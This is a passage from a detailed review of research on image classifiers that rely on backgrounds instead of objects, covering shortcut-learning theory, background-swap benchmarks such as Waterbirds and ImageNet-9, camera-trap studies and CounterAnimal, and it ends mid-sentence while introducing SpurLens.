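The other mechanism is statistical and affects even the four-point task. At the start, all examples have about the same loss, so the first step changes the background's weight in proportion to the share of typical examples minus the share of atypical ones, which is 0.8 at an association strength of 90%. Later steps reduce the background's influence, but they get smaller as the loss falls. The background's influence relative to the body's shrinks only as fast as 1 / ln *t*, where *t* is training time, so going from 1,000 steps to a million only halves it.

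To isolate this second mechanism, Nagarajan and colleagues put two copies of every image into a training set, one with a spurious feature that matched its class and one with a spurious feature that didn't. They then duplicated the matching copies until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates add no new points, so the geometry of the data stayed the same. But networks trained on the unbalanced set relied more on the spurious feature, both for digits and for small photographs.

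Puli and colleagues later showed that a model can rely on a shortcut even without overparameterisation. They trained a linear model with 300 inputs on 1,000 examples. One input determined the class, another was a shortcut that was right 90% of the time and had ten times the scale, and the rest were noise. The model classified every training example correctly. On new examples, it was right about 90% of the time when the shortcut matched the class and about 30% of the time when it didn't. It had used the noise to memorise the training examples where the shortcut was wrong, and the 298 noise inputs were more than enough because there were only about 100 such examples. A model's capacity relative to the number of exceptions seems to matter, rather than its capacity relative to the whole training set.

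Sreekumar and Boddeti's results on an easy task probably conflict with both papers less than they seem to. Networks avoided the shortcut in that task unless nearly all examples were typical, and Sreekumar and Boddeti contrast this with the failures that Nagarajan and colleagues found. But the task consists of four well-separated clusters in two dimensions, with no noise inputs for memorising exceptions and few hard cases that require large weights. It therefore closely resembles the four-point task, where Nagarajan and colleagues also found no geometric reason for a shortcut.

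Their results on model size help to explain why other papers disagree about its effect. Larger networks used the shortcut less when the relevant feature was reliable but complicated. They used it more when the clusters overlapped, so that no rule based on the relevant feature could be perfect, especially if atypical examples were scarce. Extra capacity can go into learning a difficult feature or into memorising exceptions, and only the first helps if the feature is reliable. The Waterbirds models of Sagawa and colleagues worked from the fixed output of another network, which may not have contained enough detail about the birds. That would make their task more like the one with overlapping clusters, even though the photographs show the birds clearly.

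### Whether networks abandon shortcuts later

If the shortcut comes first, longer training might remove it. Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, argue that this depends on weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all weights slightly at every step. They assume that shortcut solutions have larger weights than solutions based on relevant features. Weight decay would then slowly push a network from one to the other, after a delay proportional to

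(1 / shrinkage rate) × log(V_shortcut / V_relevant)

where each V is the squared size of the weights. Very weak decay would leave the shortcut in place, and very strong decay would prevent learning altogether.

They tested this on small photographs of ten kinds of object with coloured borders, where the colour usually matched the class. Accuracy on photographs without borders fell as the colour became more reliable:

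| Border matches the class | Accuracy without borders |
|---|---|
| 50% | 78.2% |
| 80% | 74.8% |
| 95% | 58.5% |
| 100% | 10.2% (chance is 10%) |

The evidence for weight decay is mixed. With ResNet-18, intermediate decay worked best, as predicted. Accuracy without borders was 60.0% at the weakest setting, 69.8% at the middle one and 49.5% at the strongest. Contrary to the prediction, a smaller network did better with weak decay (58–69%) than with intermediate decay (55–58%). The length of the delay also didn't match the prediction. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy stayed between about 7% and 9% at every setting. Truong and Truong attribute this to background texture being present at every level of the network, which leaves no separate set of shortcut weights for decay to remove.

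The theory also conflicts with the older ones over the size of a shortcut's weights. Sagawa, Nagarajan, Puli and their colleagues all argue that networks learn shortcuts because shortcuts need smaller weights, in which case weight decay should favour them. Truong and Truong's theory requires the weights to be larger, yet in one passage they argue that networks reach the shortcut first because its weights are smaller. Each account could be true of different data. A coloured border may require a few very large weights, while a background that spares a network from learning thousands of difficult birds may keep the weights smaller overall. Until someone measures this for natural photographs, weight decay is an unreliable way to make a classifier stop using the background.

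## Tests that swap backgrounds

A researcher can test whether a classifier relies on the background by changing the background and leaving the object as it is. If the classifier labels the same duck, pixel for pixel, "waterbird" on a lake and "landbird" in a forest, the background must have caused the change. Ordinary photographs rarely isolate the background this way, because the duck in the forest is usually a different duck, in a different pose and light.

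### The method and its control

The researcher uses a mask, which marks the object's pixels, to cut the object out, then pastes it onto backgrounds from other photographs. Some of these backgrounds are typical of the object's class and some are not, and the researcher compares the classifier's accuracy on the two sets.

It would be simpler to compare the edited pictures with the original photographs, but that would overstate the effect of the background. Cutting and pasting leaves rough edges and slivers of the old scenery, which can confuse a classifier whatever the new background shows. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, therefore pasted objects onto backgrounds from other photographs of the same class as well as onto backgrounds from random classes. One of their networks classified 96.2% of the original photographs correctly, 82.3% of the composites with same-class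 backgrounds and 76.3% of those with random ones. Accuracy fell by 19.9 points in total, but 13.9 of those points disappeared even when the background suited the class. Only the other 6.0 points reflect what kind of background it was:

background gap = accuracy on same-class backgrounds − accuracy on random backgrounds

The gap probably underestimates the effect a little. The classes in this test are broad, so a woodpecker's "same-class" background can be the sea from a photo of a gull. And with nine classes, about one in nine random backgrounds comes from the object's own class.

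### Waterbirds

The training images in Waterbirds are composites too. *Just Train Twice* (2021) describes how Sagawa and colleagues took the birds from CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species, and the backgrounds from the Places collection. Water backgrounds show the ocean or a natural lake, and land backgrounds show bamboo or broadleaf forest. Each image is classed by the bird's species. Seabirds such as albatrosses, puffins and terns count as waterbirds, as do mallards, grebes, mergansers and a few others. All other species count as landbirds.

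The birds on their usual background are also pasted cut-outs, which controls for the effect of pasting. If a model does worse on waterbirds in forests than on waterbirds at sea, pasting alone can't explain the difference.

About 95% of the training birds have their usual background, but in the validation and test sets half of each class is on land and half on water. According to *Mind the GAP* (2024), the test set has 2,255 landbirds and 642 waterbirds on each background. This makes accuracy estimates for the rare groups much more precise. An accuracy of 60% would have a standard error of about 2 points on 642 images, compared with about 6.5 points on 56, the number of waterbirds on land in the training set.

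The even split also makes "average accuracy" ambiguous. A model that correctly classifies 99% of typical images and 60% of atypical ones scores 97% if the groups are weighted by their share of the training data, and just under 80% if every test image counts equally.

Some of the labels are wrong. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) prints a list of CUB species with water or land labels that still has the Eastern Towhee, a large sparrow of woods and thickets, under "water". An automatic search for species names probably matched the "tern" in "Eastern". If so, landbirds with "Western" in their names are also mislabeled.

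CUB has roughly 59 photographs per species, so about 14 of the 642 test waterbirds on land should be towhees. A classifier that recognised every bird would score about 98% in that group. That hardly matters for a network that scores 60.0%, but it matters when comparing two remedies that differ by a point or two. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) therefore includes results on a version with corrected labels. CUB's own species labels also have an error rate of about 4%, according to *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020), though mistaking one gull for another wouldn't change the Waterbirds label.

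A more basic limitation is that researchers chose the strength of the correlation. *AIM* (2025) uses two versions of the benchmark, in which 95% and 100% of training images have matching backgrounds. Scores can depend heavily on this percentage, as they did in the coloured-border experiment by Truong and Truong. They can also depend on which species are in the rare groups. Most of the training methods compared in the 2025 paper with the corrected labels lost a notable amount of worst-group accuracy when the mix of species in those groups changed.

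Waterbirds is useful for comparing training methods under identical conditions and for showing that a network can learn to use the background even though the bird determines the label. It can't measure how often a classifier trained on ordinary bird photographs will misclassify a woodpecker beside a lake. Measuring that would require training data with the same correlation between birds and backgrounds as ordinary photographs.

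### ImageNet-9

Xiao and colleagues came closer to this in 2020, because they also tested networks that had learned from ordinary ImageNet photographs. They merged several hundred ImageNet classes into nine broad ones (dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish) and called the result ImageNet-9. It has 450 test images per class and seven edited versions:

| Version | Object | Background |
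|---|---|---|
| Only-BG-B | Black rectangle | Unchanged |
| Only-BG-T | Covered with strips of the background | Unchanged |
| No-FG | Black silhouette | Unchanged |
| Only-FG | Unchanged | Black |
| Mixed-Same | Unchanged | From another image of the same class |
| Mixed-Rand | Unchanged | From an image of a random class |
| Mixed-Next | Unchanged | From an image of the next class on the list |

The background gap is the difference in accuracy between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand. It was 6 to 14 points for five networks trained on all of ImageNet, and 13 to 22 points for five trained only on images from the nine classes.

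It isn't clear why the ImageNet-trained networks did better. One guess is that a network has to use the object to tell 1,000 classes apart, since many dog breeds are photographed on similar lawns. But when Xiao and colleagues trained networks on 144 narrow classes instead of nine broad ones, the gap shrank by only 2.3 points. Adding more images from the same classes made no noticeable difference.

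The versions without an object measure both how much information the backgrounds contain and how much of it networks extract without special training. Networks trained on backgrounds alone classified roughly 40–50% of images correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. Ordinary ImageNet-trained networks scored only 12–21% on the tiled backgrounds. Neither figure shows how much a network uses the background when an object is present, because a network could recognise lakes perfectly and still ignore them whenever there is a duck.

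It is also hard to remove every trace of an object. A network trained only on objects against black backgrounds still classified about 23% of background-only images correctly, apparently because the size of the hole indicates the size of the object. Xiao and colleagues avoided software that fills holes with plausible scenery because it might have learned that insects belong on flowers, and fill a hole in a flower with an insect.

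The network could be "fooled" on 87.5% of foregrounds, meaning that at least one background made it output the background's class instead of the object's. This figure reflects the worst case in a large search, so it is weak evidence about typical backgrounds. The other eight classes have 3,600 test images between them. If each of 3,600 backgrounds had an independent 0.06% chance of fooling the network on a given object, about 88% of objects would still be misclassified on at least one background. Real backgrounds differ much more in how often they fool the network. The most misleading insect background made it answer "insect" for 52% of non-insect objects.

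Xiao and colleagues also estimated that a network trained on ImageNet-9 needed the background for about 35% of images. They counted an image if the network classified the original correctly but misclassified the object on a random background. The estimate is probably too high because it has no same-class control. Some of those failures must come from rough edges around the pasted object, and others from the new background misleading the network, rather than from the loss of a helpful one.

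### ImageNet-OOC1k

ImageNet-9 has only two degrees of mismatch between object and background, same class and random class. *How Far Is Too Far?* (Bersch, Tran and Roig, 2026) introduced ImageNet-OOC1k, a benchmark that varies the mismatch gradually. It has 12,321 cut-out objects from 918 ImageNet classes and 1,137 backgrounds. People used filling software to remove the original object from each background, then checked the result by eye.

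The measure of mismatch comes from classifiers themselves. In its last step, an ImageNet classifier compares the image with a list of weights for each of the 1,000 classes, and similar classes tend to have similar lists. If uᵢ and uⱼ are the lists for classes i and j, their dissimilarity is

D(i, j) = 1 − (uᵢ · uⱼ) / (‖uᵢ‖ ‖uⱼ‖)

Bersch and colleagues put the values from ten classifiers on a common scale and averaged them. For each class, they then ranked the other classes by their distance from it. The "semantic distance" of a composite is the rank of the pasted object's class in the ranking for the class of the object originally in that scene.

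The distance therefore compares an object with the one originally in the scene, and takes the background into account only through that original object. Birds are close to one another, so a duck would probably count as a good match for a farmyard that once contained a hen, and a woodpecker might count as one for a lake that once contained a duck. The benchmark tests mismatches in general and is not designed to detect confusion between waterbirds and landbirds.

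The researchers tested 35 models on about 954,000 composites. The models include convolutional networks, vision transformers and one CLIP model (from a family of vision-language models trained to match images with captions), but none of the large general-purpose models of 2026. Every model's accuracy fell with distance, by about 9 to 19 points from the most similar pairings to the most dissimilar, with an average drop of 14.5. The closest pairings serve the same purpose as Mixed-Same because they are also composites.

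Pasting could still explain the decline if, for example, distant objects happened to be smaller. Bersch and colleagues checked 18 such properties and found almost no relation to distance. When they also adjusted for some backgrounds and cut-outs being harder than others, the average decline shrank from 14.5 to 9.9 points but remained in all 35 models. In a separate sample, differences in colour and brightness along the pasted edge had practically no effect.

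A more serious worry is that the test is circular, because the distances used to predict classifiers' errors came from classifiers. Models from families that weren't used to measure distance declined by 13.3 points, almost as much as models from families that were (15.4). The decline also appeared with distances from three networks pretrained in other ways, after the researchers trained a final classification layer on each.

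But this pattern doesn't appear with every measure of distance. With WordNet, a dictionary-like hierarchy of concepts, accuracy first fell and then rose as distance increased, and two measures based on how similar the pictures look gave the same U shape. "Semantic distance" is thus a slightly misleading name, because the distance that predicts the errors is how differently classifiers treat two classes, which need not match how different a person would find them.

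Given only the background, six representative models chose the correct class 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. About a quarter of their wrong answers were among the 25 classes closest to the correct one, nearly nine times as many as expected by chance. When the object was shown on plain black, plain white or noise instead, accuracy was 12 to 16 percentage points lower than on the original photographs. The models evidently rely mostly on the object but also use the background to some extent.

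Accuracy rose with distance for 76 of the 260 backgrounds in the main experiment, reversing the trend, so objects unlike the original one were easier to recognise. Most of the strongly harmful backgrounds were nature scenes, whereas streets, rooms and other human surroundings more often helped. Bersch and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that a meadow creates stronger expectations about which objects will appear than a living room, which can contain almost anything. Another possibility is that a background associated with one class makes a model confuse that class with similar ones, which would lower accuracy for the most similar pairings.

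### Evidence that gets lost inside the model

When a model misclassifies a composite, it may have failed to detect the object, or it may have detected the object and still given the wrong answer. Bersch and colleagues could tell these cases apart in a vision transformer, a network that divides the image into small squares called patches (196 in this case). The network processes the patches together with an extra summary vector, which collects information from them and determines the answer. The researchers applied the model's final classification step to each patch to see which class each one indicated.

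In most of the additional errors at large distances, few patches pointed to the object. But in some errors, which Bersch and colleagues call "found-but-lost", many patches indicated the correct class but the final answer was still wrong. In these cases, the evidence in the patches kept growing up to the last layer, where the summary vector moved away from the correct class. The correct class was still among the top five answers in 98.7% of these errors, usually in second place.

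To test whether the lost evidence could be recovered, the researchers wrote a rule that sometimes swaps the first and second answers, depending on how close their scores are and how compactly each answer's patches are grouped. The rule corrected 4,277 found-but-lost errors and spoiled 456 correct answers. Overall accuracy rose by 5.7 points, an optimistic figure because the researchers chose the rule's settings on the same images. A version with fixed settings also helped in four other vision transformers, including one that averages its patches and has no summary vector. These results don't prove that the background causes the loss, and nobody has done the equivalent analysis for convolutional networks.

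### Small objects and vision-language models

An object that fills the frame leaves little room for a misleading background. To measure how much size matters, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, built Hard-Spurious-ImageNet. They pasted each object in three sizes, in the centre or the top right corner, onto either its own emptied background or a random one. These are the results for ConvNeXt-Base, the best of their models, with the object in the centre:

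| Object's share of the image | Own background | Random background | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 79.8% | 67.4% | 12.4 points |
| 14% | 74.4% | 50.8% | 23.6 points |
| 6% | 59.6% | 20.2% | 39.5 points |

One would expect this if the model combines evidence from the bird and the background. A small or blurred bird provides weaker evidence about its class, so the background counts for more. Moving the object to the corner lowered accuracy further but didn't consistently widen the difference between the two backgrounds.

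The differences are probably too large, though, because the researchers pasted the objects as rectangular boxes instead of cutting along their outlines. Each box included some of the object's original surroundings, which blend into the original background but stand out against a random one, so the artefacts are worse there. Xiao and colleagues avoided this by taking even the matching background from a different photograph.

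In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) tested 18 CLIP-type models. They took 50 images from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to place every object in 20 kinds of surroundings, from beaches to kitchens. One CLIP model's accuracy fell by an average of 23.8 points compared with the original photographs. The drop was almost zero for some classes and more than 50 points for others.

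There is no same-class control here either, so the 23.8-point drop includes any damage from the editing. Agarwal and colleagues were wary of treating a fall in accuracy as proof of reliance on the background. They developed a method that blocks one group of image patches at a time and records how much the model's confidence in its answer falls. They called an error background-driven if the decisive patches were mostly outside the object.

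For the same CLIP model, only 15.6% of the errors on the new backgrounds were background-driven. The model got 47.8% of those images wrong, so these errors affected about 7.5% of all images, far less than the 23.8-point fall. Confusion between similar classes, such as two species of ape, was much more common. When the researchers made the objects smaller, the background-driven share of errors rose to between 28% and 51%, depending on the model. This agrees with Hard-Spurious-ImageNet, which used a quite different method.

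The 7.5% figure probably understates how much the background matters. A new background can cause errors by pointing to the wrong class or by no longer pointing to the right one. Suppose a model can barely tell two similar duck species apart by their bodies, and normally gets the answer right because one lives at sea. If the background is swapped for a kitchen, the model has to guess from the body, and the patches that decide its answer will all be on the duck. Agarwal and colleagues would count a resulting error as confusion between similar classes, even though the swap caused it.

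Swapping backgrounds can remove a substantial amount of useful information. *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* (Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas, 2025) cites an experiment in which one classifier learned from objects alone and another from backgrounds alone. The background classifier was right on nearly 75% of the images that the object classifier got wrong.

### Do pasted images tell us about real ones?

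The best reason to trust these tests is that their flaws differ. ImageNet-9 has rough outlines, Hard-Spurious-ImageNet has visible rectangles, and the images of Agarwal and colleagues come from a generative model that may have altered the objects. It is unlikely that three unrelated kinds of artefact would all produce what looks like a background effect. ImageNet-OOC1k also has the most thorough checks, and the effect remained after them.

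*Bugs in the Data* (2022) found that 12.3% of the wildlife images in ImageNet's validation set have an incorrect label. Most of this error cancels out when a researcher compares two backgrounds, because a mislabelled animal has the same wrong label on both.

It is much harder to say how large the effect would be in real photographs. A swimming duck's legs are under water, so a cut-out of it pasted into a forest has no legs. A real duck in a forest would usually have visible feet, which are good evidence that it is a waterbird. The composite's shadows and reflections are also wrong. Bersch and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effect of such visual errors from the effect of an unlikely pairing of animal and background. On the other hand, real birds in unusual places may be further away or half hidden, which would make them harder to recognise than a clean cut-out.

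The pairings in a swap test are also chosen by design, whereas in the world some mismatches are common and others almost never occur. Ducks turn up in car parks, for example, but very rarely in kitchens. Suppose a model loses 14.5 points of accuracy on atypical photographs, the average drop in ImageNet-OOC1k. Its overall accuracy falls by only 0.7 points if 5% of the photographs in use are atypical, but by more than 7 points if half of them are. Swap tests can't be used to measure that percentage, which has to come from photographs of the place where the model will be used.

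## Tests on natural photographs taken in unusual places

Unedited photographs avoid the visual errors of pasted images, and they contain only mismatches that really occur. The cost is control, because pose, distance, season and camera can all change along with the background. If a classifier does worse on ducks in car parks than on ducks on lakes, any of these differences could be the reason:

accuracy gap = effect of the background + effect of everything that changes along with it

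Much of the difficulty in these tests lies in keeping the second term small, or at least estimating it.

### Twenty camera traps

A camera trap is a camera fixed in one place that takes pictures when heat or movement triggers it. Nobody chooses the moment or the framing of each shot, so photographers' habits don't affect the pictures. The scene behind the animals stays nearly the same from one picture to the next.

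*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) used camera-trap images to test how well image recognition carries over to new places. The dataset contained 57,868 images from twenty camera locations chosen at random in the American Southwest, with 15 classes of animal, such as coyotes, bobcats and birds. Training images came from ten locations. Images taken at those ten on other days tested recognition at seen locations, and images from nine others tested it at unseen locations. The remaining location was used for tuning. Training days alternated with test days because a single cut-off date would have let seasonal changes in vegetation and animals affect the comparison.

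| Task | Seen locations | Unseen locations |
|---|---|---|
| Classify the whole picture (error) | 19.06% | 41.04% |
| Classify a crop around the animal (error) | 8.14% | 19.56% |
| Detect the animal (precision score out of 100, higher is better) | about 77 | about 71 |

The classifier's error more than doubled at unseen locations, while the detectors, which only had to draw a box around each animal, scored about six points lower. When the detectors could use the best picture from each burst of up to five, they scored about 85 at both seen and unseen locations. Detection seems to carry over to new places much better than classification does.

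Cropping removes most of the scenery, and it reduced the gap in classification error from 22.0 to 11.4 percentage points, so about half of the gap remained. A rectangular crop still contains some scenery, but other things also change with the location. For example, some cameras used infrared light and others a white flash, and the animals' usual distance and angle depend on where a camera points.

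Beery and colleagues opened the paper with its best-known pictures, three photographs of cows that were not part of this experiment, and showed the top five labels a commercial tagging service gave each one. For a cow on an alpine pasture, the labels included "cow" with 99% confidence. For cows on a beach, they were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". The third photograph, also by the sea, got "mammal" but not "cow". The photographs illustrate a habitat shortcut well, but three are too few to show how common the error is.

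### Habitat and the scene of one camera

The camera-trap experiment mixes two background cues. One is habitat. Some species prefer dry scrub to a stream bed wherever the cameras are placed, so this correlation is world-induced. The other is the scene at a particular camera, such as a boulder that happens to be in view.

The boulder can be informative because each location has its own mix of species. Suppose bobcats make up 60% of the animals at the camera with the boulder, but only 10% at another camera in the same kind of scrub. A network trained on thousands of pictures from both can learn to associate the boulder with bobcats. This helps on new pictures from the same camera but not elsewhere. Part of the gap in the table may therefore reflect an advantage at seen locations that can't transfer to new ones.

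The bobcats do live near that boulder, so the correlation isn't an error in the data. But it is strong only because the sample contains ten scenes, each repeated many times. If the same number of pictures came from thousands of cameras, each boulder would appear in only a handful of them and recognizing it would hardly help a classifier, while scrub would still predict the same species. The correlation with a single camera's scene is therefore closer to sampling-induced.

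The follow-up tests fit this reading. Beery and colleagues found that training on more pictures from the same ten locations hardly helped. Accuracy on crops from unseen locations was 80.6% with a quarter of each location's pictures, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them. Varying the number of locations between two and ten also made little difference. The team expected the gap to narrow with far more than ten locations but didn't test that.

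The experiment provides much less evidence about reliance on habitat, because Beery and colleagues deliberately stayed within one region so that plants and animals would be similar everywhere. To measure this reliance, a researcher would need the same species at new cameras in both familiar and unfamiliar habitats. The extra loss in the unfamiliar habitats would then be the better estimate.

### From Africa to America

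In a newer test, the training and test pictures differ in almost every way. *WildIng* (Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo, 2026) trained models on camera-trap pictures from the Serengeti in Africa and tested them on the American pictures used by Beery and colleagues. A CLIP model with a small trainable add-on correctly classified 84.77% of the African pictures and 16.17% of the American ones.

The 68.6-point fall is far too large to explain by scenery alone. The two continents have different animals, and the set-up allows the species lists to differ, so a model may have to name animals it never saw in training. Santamaria and colleagues attribute the fall only partly to the environment, which for them includes lighting as well as background.

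Their own model, WildIng, starts from crops of the animals, which already removes most of the scenery. It then adds words. A language model writes short descriptions of each species, and a second model describes the animal in the picture. WildIng compares the species descriptions with both the picture and its description:

score = α × match with the picture + (1 − α) × match with the picture's description

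The weight α lies between 0 and 1. The idea is that "spotted coat, short tail" fits a bobcat in any country, while pixels change with the light and the camera. Santamaria and colleagues report that the method raised the accuracy of BioCLIP, a CLIP-type model for biology, by 30% when the training and test images came from different continents. Since the images were cropped, the gain is better evidence that the method copes with new regions in general than that it ignores backgrounds.

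### Telling one jaguar from another

Background can also reveal which individual is in a picture. Biologists who count jaguars have to recognise each animal by its unique pattern of spots. In *Are We Recognizing the Jaguar or Its Background?*, Rueda-Toicen, Martin and colleagues (2026) tested for this effect on citizen scientists' photographs from the Pantanal, a wetland in Brazil. The test set has 371 photographs of 31 jaguars. For each photograph, a model ranks the other 370 by similarity, and it scores well if photographs of the same jaguar rank near the top.

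The researchers then made two edited versions of every photograph. One shows only the jaguar. In the other, image-generating software has replaced the jaguar with plausible scenery, which avoids leaving a jaguar-shaped hole. The measure is a ratio:

background ratio = score on backgrounds alone / score on jaguars alone

At a ratio of 1, a model matches the photographs as well without the jaguar as without the scenery. None of the models below had any training on these jaguars:

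| Model | Score on whole photographs (maximum 1) | Background ratio |
|---|---|---|
| MiewID-MSv3 | 0.303 | 0.59 |
| DINOv3-ViT | 0.298 | 0.77 |
| MiewID-MSv2 | 0.297 | 0.52 |
| I-JEPA | 0.238 | 1.17 |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 0.200 | 1.03 |

The most informative comparison is between MiewID-MSv2 and EfficientNetV2-M, because they share a network design. MiewID-MSv2, which was trained on wildlife pictures, has half the ratio of EfficientNetV2-M, which was trained on ImageNet. What a model has learned to look for evidently has a large effect on the ratio. But a model can rank well without having a low ratio. DINOv3-ViT scores almost as well as the MiewID models on whole photographs but draws much more information from the background.

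The ratio can be high because a model is good at matching scenery or because it is bad at matching coats. Like the background-only scores on ImageNet-9, it doesn't show what a model uses when the scenery and the coat are both present. Rueda-Toicen and colleagues also used software-drawn masks without correcting them by hand, and these sometimes miss parts of a jaguar behind vegetation.

It is also unclear why the scenery predicts which jaguar is in a photograph. Jaguars keep to home ranges, so part of the correlation is presumably world-induced. Another part probably comes from photographing the same jaguar several times during one encounter on a riverbank. The researchers removed near-duplicates, but they compared only the cut-out jaguars, so two different poses on the same bank would both remain in the dataset. Grouping the photographs by date and place would show how much of the background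 score comes from single encounters.

### CounterAnimal

Camera-trap tests compare one place with another, while Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) compared kinds of background within a species in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*. For each animal on their list, they downloaded the latest 300 to 800 photographs from iNaturalist, removed poor ones and labelled the backgrounds by hand with words such as "water", "snow", "grass" and "road". The resulting dataset, CounterAnimal, covers 45 animals, with 7,174 "easy" photographs and 5,926 "hard" ones.

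The CLIP model that they used to build the collection shows some large differences:

| Animal | Easy background | Accuracy | Hard background | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polar bear | Snow | 97.6% | Grass | 70.9% |
| Black swan | Water | 93.6% | Earth | 68.9% |
| Flamingo | Water | 79.7% | Sky | 55.5% |
| Vulture | Sky | 87.8% | Tree | 41.8% |
| Dung beetle | Earth | 56.9% | Human hand | 17.0% |

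Averaged over all 45 animals, this model's accuracy fell from 67.1% to 37.0%. Every other CLIP model that Wang and colleagues tested also did worse on the hard group, by about 7 to 24 points. Larger models and models with carefully filtered training data had smaller gaps, but simply adding training data made little difference, as one would expect of a world-induced correlation. One network design had a gap of 20.9 points after training on 400 million image–text pairs and 20.0 after training on two billion.

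The best models have smaller gaps partly because they make fewer errors of every kind. The error rate of OpenAI's ViT-B/32 rises from 30.9% to 54.4% on the hard group, while that of a ViT-H/14, one of the strongest models, rises from 9.8% to 16.3%. The gap is 23.5 points for the ViT-B/32 and 6.6 for the ViT-H/14, but the error rates rise by similar factors, 1.8 and 1.7. The stronger model's errors are therefore almost as concentrated on the hard backgrounds.

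### How the choice of photographs affects the gap

Wang and colleagues defined "easy" and "hard" backgrounds by the accuracy of one CLIP model, not by how often an animal appears on them. They measured the model's accuracy for each animal on every background and kept the animals for which accuracy varied by more than 5%. For each of these animals, they labeled the background with the highest accuracy "easy" and the one with the lowest "hard". They then tested that model, among others, on the same photographs.

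This choice enlarges the measured gap even if the background has no effect. Suppose a model recognises some animal 70% of the time everywhere, and there are 130 photographs on each of four backgrounds. Each measured accuracy then has a standard error of about 4 points, and the highest and lowest of the four will differ by about 8 points on average by chance alone. A threshold of 5% does little to exclude such chance differences. The choice also depended on the wording of the text that CLIP compares with the picture. Averaging over 80 phrasings instead of using the original one shrank the selecting model's gap from 30.2 to 23.5 points.

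Wang and colleagues provide a useful check by repeating the procedure with an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 as the selecting model:

| Model | Gap when CLIP selects | Gap when ResNet-50 selects |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, the CLIP selector | 30.2 points | 19.7 points |
| OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/32 | 23.5 points | 19.8 points |
| OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 | 15.1 points | 14.1 points |
| ResNet-50, the ImageNet selector | 15.4 points | 27.7 points |
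| ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet | 10.0 points | 18.4 points |
| ConvNeXt-L trained on ImageNet | 7.7 points | 12.7 points |

Each model used to select photographs has an accuracy gap more than 10 points larger on its own selection than on the other. The main finding that ImageNet models are more robust than CLIP models on CounterAnimal therefore depends heavily on which model was used to select the photographs. On the second selection, the ImageNet models generally have the larger gaps. Chance can't fully explain this, because ImageNet models not used for that selection also did worse on it. Wang and colleagues conclude that the two families learned different spurious features from different training data, which seems right, but the two selections don't show which family is more robust.

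Later papers call the two groups "common" and "rare", but the selection also makes these names imprecise. Wang and colleagues checked whether the easy backgrounds were more common by counting backgrounds among the top search results for each animal in LAION-5B, a huge collection of web images. The easy background was more frequent for 36 of the 44 animals they list, often by a wide margin. Polar bears, for example, appeared on snow in 17 pictures and on grass in 1. But bramblings appeared more often against the sky, their "hard" background, than on grass.

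In 2025, Janouskova and colleagues tested two models that had not been used to choose the photographs. They weighted every photograph equally, whereas Wang and colleagues weighted every species equally, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

| Model | Common backgrounds | Rare backgrounds | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP2, a vision-language model | 91.95% | 82.42% | 9.5 points |
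| ConvNeXtV2-Tiny, trained on ImageNet | 87.26% | 71.62% | 15.6 points |

The vision-language model has the smaller gap here, though it is also a much larger model. Both models make about 2.2 times as many errors on the rare backgrounds as on the common ones.

### How much of the gap is background

Vultures usually have their wings spread against the sky and folded in a tree. The gap for vultures could come from pose, which CounterAnimal does not label. Agarwal and colleagues make the same objection about flamingos, whose poses differ between the two groups.

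They also applied their method for locating the parts of a picture that decide the model's answer to a CLIP model on CounterAnimal. The model misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones, but the background drove only 6.23% of the errors in the easy group and 7.26% in the hard group. As a share of all photographs, background-driven errors rose from 2.0% to 3.4%, and this rise accounts for about a tenth of the 14.5-point gap in error rates. Most errors were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar labelled as a cheetah. They also found correct answers that depended on the background, including a water ouzel (a bird of fast streams) that the model recognised by the water.

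A tenth is probably too low, because the method misses errors that arise when a helpful background is absent. Janouskova and colleagues removed most of the background by giving their models only a crop around the animal. This narrowed the gap by about a quarter for ConvNeXt, to 11.5 points, and by about a sixth for SigLIP2, to 7.9 points. These estimates may also be low, because the crops still contain some scenery. But by both methods, which are quite different, most of the gap in CounterAnimal comes from something other than the scenery around the animal.

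This result does not show that backgrounds are harmless in ordinary photographs, because Wang and colleagues removed the pictures in which background matters most, those where the animal was largely hidden or did not fill most of the frame. Removing them may be one reason the effect looks smaller here than in ImageNet-OOC1k. A better test would keep these pictures, label the pose and size of each animal, and compare only photographs that match on both.

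### Missed objects and invented ones

Wang and colleagues tested two early multimodal language models, which take pictures as well as text and answer in words, by letting them choose among 20 easily confused names. MiniGPT-4's accuracy fell from 48.0% on easy backgrounds to 39.7% on hard ones, and LLaVA-1.5's fell from 40.1% to 30.1%. Wang and colleagues note that these gaps are smaller than those of many CLIP models, but the two models were also right much less often on easy backgrounds. Relative to its accuracy on easy backgrounds, MiniGPT-4 lost 17% and LLaVA-1.5 lost 25%, compared with about 17% for OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 in the same test.

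Training with captions doesn't seem to prevent the shortcut either. Wang and colleagues trained CLIP models further on pictures in which each of nine kinds of object had its own background colour 80% of the time. Some captions named only the object, and others also named the colour of the background. Neither kind made the models noticeably more robust than ordinary training with class labels, even though the fuller captions named object and background separately. This result conflicts with WildIng less than it appears to, because WildIng uses a written description of the animal when it classifies a picture, while these captions were available only in training.

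A model that answers questions can also fail in a way that an ordinary classifier can't. A classifier has to pick a class for every picture, but a language model can report a duck on an empty pond. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing What's Not There*, test for both kinds of error with a procedure called SpurLens. A language model suggests things that often accompany an object, such as reeds for a duck. An object detector then sorts real photographs by whether they contain the companion, and the tester asks the model whether the object is there. This gives two comparisons:

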